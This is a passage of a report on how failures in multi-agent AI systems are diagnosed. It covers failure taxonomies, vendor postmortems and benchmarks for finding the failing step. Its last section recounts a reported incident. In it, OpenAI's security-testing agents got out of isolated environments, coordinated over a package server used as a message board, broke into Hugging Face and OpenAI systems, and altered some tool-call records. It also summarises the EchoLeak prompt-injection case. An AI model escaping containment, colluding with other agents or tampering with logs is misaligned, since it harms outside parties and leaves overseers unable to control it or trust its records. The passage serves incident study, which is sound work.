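| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checks the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The names of the categories imply a cause for each failure. An agent might repeat steps because its instructions are poor or because its model is bad at keeping track, but MAST counts every repetition under system design. Cemri and colleagues defend this emphasis with an experiment on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, in which they kept the model the same and changed only the system around it. Clearer roles raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added check of the finished program against the original task raised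 it by 15.6. This is good evidence that design matters, though a stronger model might have helped as well.

A later experiment changed the models instead. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained three small models to share what they knew with other agents, then had a language model label their conversations with MAST. The proportion with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and with a checking failure from 58.8% to 53.5%. The proportion with a system design failure barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.3%. Perhaps training cannot repair a poor design. With design failures found in so many conversations, the label may also cover something too common to explain much.

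Finding one of these behaviours in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that incorrect checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, which makes it a plausible cause. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones, so runs often succeeded despite it.

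MAST also reflects the systems it came from, in which agents worked in a shared process under one operator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents with separate owners and private information. Some MAST failures, such as a lost shared conversation, cannot occur in these systems, but other failures occur that MAST does not name. For example, an agent's choice of partner may depend on how a description is worded, or the agent may never discover that another agent could have done the job.

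### When a repair makes things worse

Engineers met similar problems in machine-learning systems long before language-model agents. Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to describe one, *entanglement*, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model combines many input signals and gives each a weight that depends on the others, so if one signal changes, the best weights for all the rest may change too. The same applies to settings, training data and almost anything else an engineer might adjust.

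Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on whether each of 100 payments is fraudulent. Each is wrong about 10 payments, but no two are wrong about the same one, so the majority is always right. An engineer then improves the first model so that it is wrong about only 6 payments, but the second model is also wrong about those 6. The majority now makes 6 mistakes instead of none, even though the first model does better when tested on its own.

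Entanglement also leads to *masking*, in which one component compensates for another's fault and so hides it. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that trains on a badly calibrated signal and learns to adjust for the error. When the signal's owners later correct the calibration, the model keeps adjusting for the old error, and its results get worse. The owners may not know that the model uses their signal, since other teams often pick up a signal without telling anyone. An investigator would see that the trouble began on the day the owners corrected the signal. The paper reports engineers' experience without measuring these effects, but a study at ETH Zurich and Microsoft Research soon measured them.

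*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the image, and a reranker chose the best caption. To learn what would happen if each component did its job properly, the researchers paid online workers to correct each one's output by hand, since nobody had built better components. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions. The full set of repairs for 1,000 images cost $1,850.

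| What the workers corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to be more worth improving than the reranker. Correcting the list of activities gave slightly worse captions than leaving it alone. The difference was about seven images and could be chance, but individual captions show how a correction can make the output worse. Given a corrected list, the old language model sometimes produced nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got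 worse because the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

Blame could be just as hard to divide when no repair was involved. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had produced the word with a low score, the language model had used it in an odd sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the three components' contributions to the error.

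Over the whole set, though, the components look fairly separable. Repairing them one at a time gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, which add up to 27.5, and repairing all three at once gained 29.1. A manager deciding where to spend money could learn a lot from this experiment, even if she could not explain the blender. *Towards Accountable AI* (2018), a follow-up by Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz from the same group, also looked at overall patterns. It introduced tools for describing the conditions, in the image or inside the system, under which a captioning pipeline tended to fail.

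The pipeline is now obsolete because a single model can caption a photograph. But companies still surround such models with many other components, which can also compensate for one another.

### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Some suspected the company of quietly lowering quality to save money. Anthropic denied this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and blamed three separate bugs in the software and servers that run the models. The account is Anthropic's own, but it is unusually detailed.

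The first bug began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens at once, and some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had far more, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first. The problem was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's.

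The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally caused a high probability to be given to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

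In the third case, a workaround for one fault hid another. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes discarded the most probable next token on TPUs, even at a setting that should always select it. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could give different tokens the highest probability, so the engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. This exposed the second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only in certain configurations and when the server handled certain numbers of requests together.

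Both the rewrite and the faulty shortcut caused the bad answers under the but-for test, since removing either would have prevented them. An engineer who looked only at recent changes would have found the rewrite, which was a correct repair. The shortcut was harder to find because its behaviour depended on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time.

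Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations before releasing changes, and tried the changes on small groups of users first. These checks should have caught a drop in quality. Anthropic says they missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so it could pass a test even when server faults were making its answers unsatisfactory to users. The test results also varied a good deal for ordinary reasons, so a small decline did not stand out. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback.

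The overlap between the bugs caused further delay. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, while many users noticed nothing. Taken together, the complaints seemed to describe a random decline, and at first they looked like the complaints any popular product gets. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's server change, which had seemed routine.

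Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and then dealt with the bugs one at a time. It reversed the setting behind the stray characters on 2 September. It corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after that bug began, and finished the repair on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September. It first saw the token-selection bug in a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, and undid the change there on 4 September. It later found that user reports about Opus 3 fit the same bug, and undid the change for that model on 12 September, the day it announced on its public status page that it had identified the causes. To isolate the fault, engineers wrote a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on TPUs. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the change there as a precaution, and it is still unknown whether the bug ever harmed that model's answers.

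### Later cases, and what access makes possible

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another round of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes to the company's products. This time the underlying servers were unaffected. One change, on 4 March, reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, to shorten waiting times. Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after users objected. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but when engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, much as Sculley and colleagues would have predicted.

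The remaining change, on 26 March, contained a bug. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every turn. Users saw the agent repeat itself and forget why it was doing things. Some also complained about reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each deletion stopped the system from reusing stored work.

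Anthropic traced the bug to the point where Claude Code's handling of past messages, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning meet. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments, one of which changed how the product displayed reasoning, then hid it from the company's staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. With all the relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

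These cases suggest that engineers can explain failures in complex AI systems. The faults overlapped, hid one another and produced misleading symptoms, but within weeks engineers had explained most of what happened, because they could read the code, compare versions and undo one change at a time. A customer who got a bad answer from Sonnet 4 on 31 August could do none of this. Even in the worst hour, 84% of requests went to the right servers, so she could not tell whether a bug had caused her bad answer or the model had made an ordinary mistake.

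Companies probably find the cause of a failure less often than published postmortems suggest, since they have more reason to write one when they have found something. OpenAI's report on Codex, its coding agent, was less conclusive. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (31 October 2025), Tibo and the Codex team reported that they had found no single large problem behind complaints of declining quality. They believed the cause was a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and smaller faults.

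The investigators had missed at least one fault. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces a slowdown to a security change that OpenAI released on 1 October. The change removed a setting that tells other programs where to find the software libraries they need. Without it, Fitch explains, a program often finds a different library and runs much more slowly instead of stopping with an error. This may not have been what most users were complaining about, since slow tools differ from poor answers, and OpenAI may have been right that no single fault explained everything. But the slowdown outlasted an investigation by people with full access to the system. Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and the fix went into the code the next day, 100 days after the first affected release.

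## How well can experts and AI judges find the failing step?

Someone investigating a failed agent often has only its trace, without the access that Anthropic's engineers had. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well people and AI judges can find the failing step from a trace. An *AI judge* here is a language model that reads the trace of a failed run and names the component and step at fault.

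### Who&When, the first benchmark

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. In each one, a team of agents gave a wrong answer to a question that took several steps of searching and reasoning. In 126 cases a program had assembled the team, and these traces, called "short" below, have at most ten steps. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with jobs such as browsing the web and opening files. Those traces, called "long" below, run from 5 to 130 steps.

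Zhang and colleagues divided the traces among three experts in AI agents, who spent 31, 30 and 23 hours on them, or about 27 minutes per failure. Much of the work was checking. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, the expert had to visit the same websites to see whether the fact was there. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of the labels, and the three discussed these until they all agreed. Because each trace went to a single expert at first, the study cannot show how often two experts working alone would have named the same step.

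The researchers then gave the traces to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and tried three ways of questioning it. In the *all-at-once* procedure, the judge reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* procedure, it reads from the beginning, checks for a mistake after each step, and stops when it finds one. In *binary search*, it picks the half of the trace that seems to contain the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A trace of 64 steps takes six questions this way, but if the judge gets the first one wrong, it can't reach the right step.

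| Procedure (GPT-4o) | Right agent, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report best accuracies of 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the failing step. Both figures are averaged over short and long traces, and over tests in which the judge did and did not know the correct answer to the original question. No single procedure achieved both results. The all-at-once procedure did best on agents, because a judge that reads the whole trace can compare them, but it has trouble picking one step out of a long text. The step-by-step procedure did best on steps, although a judge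 that stops at the first suspicious step doesn't see what happened afterward.

On short traces, GPT-4o was hardly better than chance at finding the failing step, and the all-at-once procedure was worse than chance. On long traces, 7.9% is nearly twice what guessing would achieve, but still of little use to a developer. All three procedures scored close to zero on the longest traces, with more than 90 steps. Zhang and colleagues did somewhat better by using the all-at-once procedure to identify the responsible agent, then going step by step through only that agent's actions. This found 12.3% of the failing steps in long traces, but the judge had to process almost nine times as much text as with the all-at-once procedure alone.

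### What the judge gets to see

Some of these failures were impossible to attribute from the evidence supplied. Who&When records each agent's outputs but not its inputs, such as its instructions, earlier messages and search results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the failing step from outputs alone. In the earlier returns budget example, the second agent's output alone would not show whether it had ignored the gap in the data or never received the file.

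The paper's own dataset, TraceElephant, keeps the inputs. It also describes each system, including its agents, their standing instructions, their tools and its code. It has 220 failures from three systems, one of them an agent that repairs software. Three people with experience of building such systems labelled the failures, and the paper measures how far they agreed before any discussion. Its measure is *Krippendorff's alpha*,

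α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement that occurred and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if people chose labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, so on steps they disagreed about a third as much as random choice would. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values below 0.8, and suggested 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. The step labels fall just short of that, even though the annotators had complete traces and a shared definition.

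GPT-4o did much better with the full record. The best judge that worked from the trace alone could open any step, and it named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the descriptions of the system, these figures fell to 57% and 23%. Without the inputs they were 56% and 19%, and without either they were 54% and 17%. Removing both therefore reduced the judge's accuracy by almost half on steps but by less than a fifth on agents.

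Even with everything recorded, the judge missed more than two-thirds of the failing steps. In Magentic-One runs, it found 8% of failing steps in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early mistakes in that system often concern how to divide up the task and may show no effect until much later, while a broken tool call near the end is obvious.

A judge can also fail because of how the trace is laid out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, repeated the all-at-once test on Who&When. GPT-4o named a step that did not exist, such as step 12 of a ten-step run, in 14% of long traces and 21% of short ones. Printing a number beside each step raised accuracy from 6% to 21% on long traces and from 15% to 40% on short ones. GPT-4o had apparently been finding many of the right steps but giving them the wrong numbers.

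*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent added no new information, but it raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on short traces from 21% to 48%. The newer Claude Opus 5 gained only about two points. It scored 46% without the grouping, so it could probably already follow the raw log.

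### Newer models

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent comparison of prompted models. On short traces, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best, finding the exact step in 52% of cases. On long traces, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 39%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long traces, compared with the 54% GPT-4o had reached.

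The percentages come from test sets of only 63 short and 28 long traces, because the researchers needed the rest to train other methods. The 39% is 11 correct answers out of 28, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 58% (the 95% confidence interval). Bakish and colleagues tested Opus 5 on nearly all of Who&When and got lower figures. It found the step in 46% of short traces and 22% of long ones when it read each trace all at once, and in 42% and 26% when it went step by step. A fair estimate is that these models find the exact step about half the time in runs of ten steps or fewer, and between a quarter and a third of the time in long runs. Neither group tested the newest models, so this estimate may already be too low.

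Knowing the correct answer to the original question also no longer helps. It raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on short traces from 15% to 26%, but Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than without it. Perhaps newer models can usually tell on their own that the agents' answer is wrong, and their remaining difficulty is finding the failing step.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether seven small open models contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. They recorded the numbers inside each model as it finished processing each step, then trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to pick out the failing step from those numbers. With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the best prompt found 14% of the failing steps in short traces and 7% in long ones. The probe found 48% and 29%, close to what much larger models achieve by answering in words.

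The probe had an advantage over the prompted model because it had learned from labelled examples, and some of its success may come from learning where annotators tend to place mistakes. But when the researchers strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attended to the failing step and the parts that produced its answer, the accuracy of its stated answers on short traces rose to 30%. The model therefore already had at least some of the information but was failing to use it. It is unknown whether the same is true of frontier models, because outsiders cannot inspect their internals in this way.

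### Methods built for the task

Other researchers have built tools to find the failing step, some by training a model on failures where that step is already known. AgenTracer-8B, a small model of this kind, found 37% of the failing steps in short traces and 21% in long ones, according to figures that Bakish and colleagues collected. That was well above GPT-4o in 2025, but general models have since overtaken it on short traces without special training.

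Another approach is to turn the trace into a graph. In Bakish and colleagues' version, one agent builds the graph, with arrows showing what each action took from earlier ones. A second agent starts from a suspicious action and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if the original log confirms that the error came from there. With Opus 5, this method found 55% of the failing steps in short traces and 29% in long ones. It helps most when the mistake comes later in the run. For mistakes at step 5 or later in short traces, Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 11% to 41%. *DCFA* also builds a graph, then has a model predict how the run would have ended if a suspected step had been correct. It reports step-level accuracy up to 8.27% better than earlier methods.

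A third family of methods compares runs. FAMAS repeats a failed task many times and looks for actions that are more common when the task fails. Its reported accuracy is 41% on long traces, one of the highest figures for them, but only 24% on short ones. OAT instead learns what successful runs look like and flags departures from that pattern. When Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, it found only 17% of the failing steps in short traces and 10% in long ones.

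The SOAP method needs only failed runs, without labels for the step at fault. It accounts for the fact that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. The click looked harmless, while the later attempts to recover looked plainly wrong. SOAP uses a small model's internal signals to score how unusual each step is, then passes part of each score back to the earlier steps the model attended to. It found 48% of the failing steps in short traces and 34% in long ones.

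| Judge | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces | Traces tested (short, long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 8% | 126, 58 |
| GPT-5, all at once, numbered steps (Ma and colleagues) | 46% | 24% | 126, 58 |
| Best prompted model on each set (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% | 39% | 63, 28 |
| Opus 5, all at once (Bakish and colleagues) | 46% | 22% | 125, 58 |
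| Opus 5 with a graph (Bakish and colleagues) | 55% | 29% | 125, 58 |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 48% | 34% | 63, 29 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because with 58 long traces, one more correct answer adds 1.7 percentage points. Published results can also be hard to repeat. TraceElephant tried to rebuild four specialised methods, including AgenTracer and FAMAS, and could not match the reported performance of any of them. Bakish and colleagues ran the released code of another graph method, CHIEF, with Opus 5 and found the failing step in 19% of long traces. The CHIEF paper had reported 29% with an older Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

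### Weak judges or a flawed question?

In and colleagues think the low scores are due more to the benchmarks than to the judges. Of all the steps that at least one of their three experts marked as faulty, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. If experts see several plausible answers, a benchmark that accepts only one will count reasonable answers as wrong.

In and colleagues therefore scored judges on ranked lists of steps. Each model examined a run three times, and the researchers ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They compared this ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives most weight to the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's runs, where a random ranking scores 0.13. On runs from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for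 a random ranking. The researchers conclude that language models can do the job well and that this was not visible in earlier benchmarks.

The scores do show skill, though a ranking can earn partial credit, unlike a single answer. Newer models also do far better than chance when only one answer counts, so the single-answer rule cannot be the main reason GPT-4o looked so poor. The experts disagreed partly because In and colleagues, who wanted independent views, gave them no guidance on what a correct run should look like. TraceElephant's annotators, who had to choose one step under a common definition, agreed fairly well. The definition probably helped a good deal, but nobody can say exactly how much because the two studies measured agreement differently.

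Ma and colleagues tested the labels more directly by re-examining 29 of the long Who&When cases, and judged 14 of the labels uncertain for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In nine cases, the agents had tried several strategies, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was to blame. In seven, the reviewers could find no clear mistake at the labelled step. One run had the first two problems. The agents tried four times to find a web page, first by scrolling and then with a calendar. During the second attempt, the lead agent told the browsing agent to click something that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

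GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of its answers on the 14 uncertain cases and 53% on the other 15. GPT-4o agreed in 24% and 44%. The stronger model agreed more with the firm labels and less with the uncertain ones. We would expect this if some of the uncertain labels were wrong, but so few cases provide only weak evidence.

The gap between 7% and 53% probably exaggerates the effect of bad labels, because the cases with firm labels were also easier. In five of those 15, the labelled step contains a hard-to-miss error message from the service that runs the model. Ma and colleagues ran each case three times. If GPT-5 found the failing step in these five every time, it found it in only 30% of its attempts at the other ten. The researchers had also compared the models' answers with the labels, which may have influenced which labels they doubted. In the seven cases with no visible mistake, the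 label may be wrong, or the mistake may be visible only in the missing inputs, so these cases don't show that the question has no answer.

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the faults themselves. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into successful runs to make them fail, then checked the results by hand. This gave them 303 failures with a known location. GPT-5.1 found the exact step in about 3% of them when it read the whole run at once and in less than 2% when it went step by step. The researchers' own system, AgentScope, found it in about 30% using the same model. AgentScope checks a run separately for each of ten kinds of failure before choosing one.

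This is the best evidence that judges are weak, since nobody had to guess where the fault was. But 3% is suspiciously low for a model that found over 20% of the failing steps in short Who&When traces. GPT-5.1 came within three steps of the fault 19% of the time, so it may have been miscounting, as GPT-4o did. Some planted faults also have no single obvious location. If an agent repeats the same search five times, a judge could reasonably name the first repetition or the last.

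Bi and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tested GPT-5.1 on Who&When. The model often named a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the point where an agent should have checked its answer or the point where it submitted that answer. Who&When counts this as wrong because its label is usually the first mistake. The later step might be right under TraceElephant's rule, which is to label the point at which failure became inevitable.

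The 2025 scores understated AI judges' ability because GPT-4o miscounted steps, lacked the agents' inputs and was graded against some doubtful labels. But current models still miss many failures whose location is clear, especially early mistakes in long runs. The objection to asking for a single failing step is strongest for runs with several separate attempts or a fault shared between agents, where one answer leaves out something important. In many other runs, experts can agree on the step once they have a rule for choosing it and a full record of the run.

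An inexact answer may still be useful to developers. Bakish and colleagues report that their method came within three steps of the labeled step in 84% of short traces, but those traces average only about nine steps, so that window covers most of the run. A near miss saves more work on long traces, where GPT-4o, given the whole trace at once, came within five steps of the label 43% of the time.

Judges that are unreliable on any single run can still be useful across many runs. In Zhang and colleagues' test, all three procedures correctly identified the Magentic-One agent most often at fault. However, a judge that always blamed the busiest agent might do equally well, which is why Bi and colleagues leave agent-level accuracy out of their tests.

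Asking several models seems to help more than asking one model several times. In tests by In and colleagues, the best combination of three models, each asked once, scored 0.50 on Magentic-One's runs, compared with 0.44 for the best single model asked three times. If the top entry on such a list is wrong, a developer working down it loses an hour or so, but a supplier could lose a contract. That supplier would have good reason to ask for better evidence than a judge that misses most of the failing steps in long runs.

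## What can the records of an incident fail to show?

Better evidence usually requires better logs, but engineers mostly design logs to help with routine debugging, limit storage costs and comply with privacy rules. The system may never have recorded what an investigator needs, or someone may have since deleted it.

### What logs leave out

When a log omits the agents' inputs, it can be impossible to find the failing step, as the Who&When traces showed. Without those inputs, it can also be unclear why an agent obeyed an attacker. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public information does not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator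 would need the email, the text that reached the model, and the model's reasoning.

Logs often omit which versions of the model and its instructions were in use. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Someone who had only the conversations could not have known whether the instructions had changed, the model had changed, or neither.

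If the records lack reliable times, an investigator may be unable to put events in order. Suppose the shop in the refund example corrected its policy at ten o'clock, and an agent quoted the old policy at about the same time. If the agent read the policy before ten, it correctly reported what was there. If it read the policy later, it was probably using a stored copy, and other agents may still be doing the same.

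An agent's log also shows only what the agent asked an outside service to do and what came back. If a customer asks for one kettle and receives two, the agent may have ordered twice, or there may already have been a kettle in the shopping cart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers record the state of a tool, such as the contents of the cart, before, during and after an agent uses it.

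Companies also delete logs to protect privacy and save on storage. In 2025, according to the same paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If a person learns in June that an agent gave her employer false information in March, the log of what the agent read may already be gone. Deletion also makes it harder to tell whether the same fault had occurred before. The paper suggests keeping complete logs for a set period, and for longer from the start where mistakes could be serious. It also suggests extending the period when an incident needs investigation, which helps only if somebody notices the incident before the logs are deleted.

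### One break-in, two sets of records

Sometimes another company has the missing records. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that Hugging Face had used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials involved, but still did not know which model was responsible. The company thought the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely available model without safeguards.

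The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to its technical report on the incident, the company was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. But the agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to reach the internet and one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

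OpenAI did not know this when it read Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with a third company. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same third-party account. The companies learned that they were investigating the same incident only by comparing records.

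OpenAI had had some of the evidence for weeks. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or its significance at the time.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days on site between 30 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message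 board with over 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free model credits.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. This scope left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training, a question METR had included in its own earlier outline for such inquiries. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents came to attack Hugging Face, but not why these models were inclined to behave that way. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report and limited it to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the removals did not matter to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

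The investigators' first set of records was misleading. OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators kept seeing the word PHASEONE on the message board and took it for a stage in some large project. After OpenAI provided a fuller set, they realised it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. To check how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found 93 of the actions and a likely author for six of the remaining messages. They concluded that the new set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

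Most of the transcripts still lacked small parts, either because an agent's environment had reset and erased recent history or because the transcript ended too soon. About 7% also contained tool-call records that agents had altered, although all the alterations the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, when agents probably already had enough control of the server to edit old messages. The investigators think such edits are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

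The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. The investigators used the times that agents happened to see, for example in a website's reply, to estimate the rest. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from those around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor guide to accuracy in the long gaps between them, where estimates could be off by hours. The estimates are good enough to date the main stages of the attack, but not always to determine which of two agents had an idea first.

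Even exact times would not show whether one agent had influenced another. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox on the message board where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent did the same. The investigators believe the second agent came up with the idea independently, even though it acted later, because it described the mailbox as a new convention in its reasoning.

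Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they had AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, and the three people checked what they could. Wijk and colleagues say such agents are often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the analyst agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious.

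GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed it. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but no one could have done the job by hand in the time available. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It used a freely available model instead.

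The other 95% or so of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use the model. Deactivating it was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not test how the model would have behaved if, say, every exercise had been solvable.

### What they could still establish

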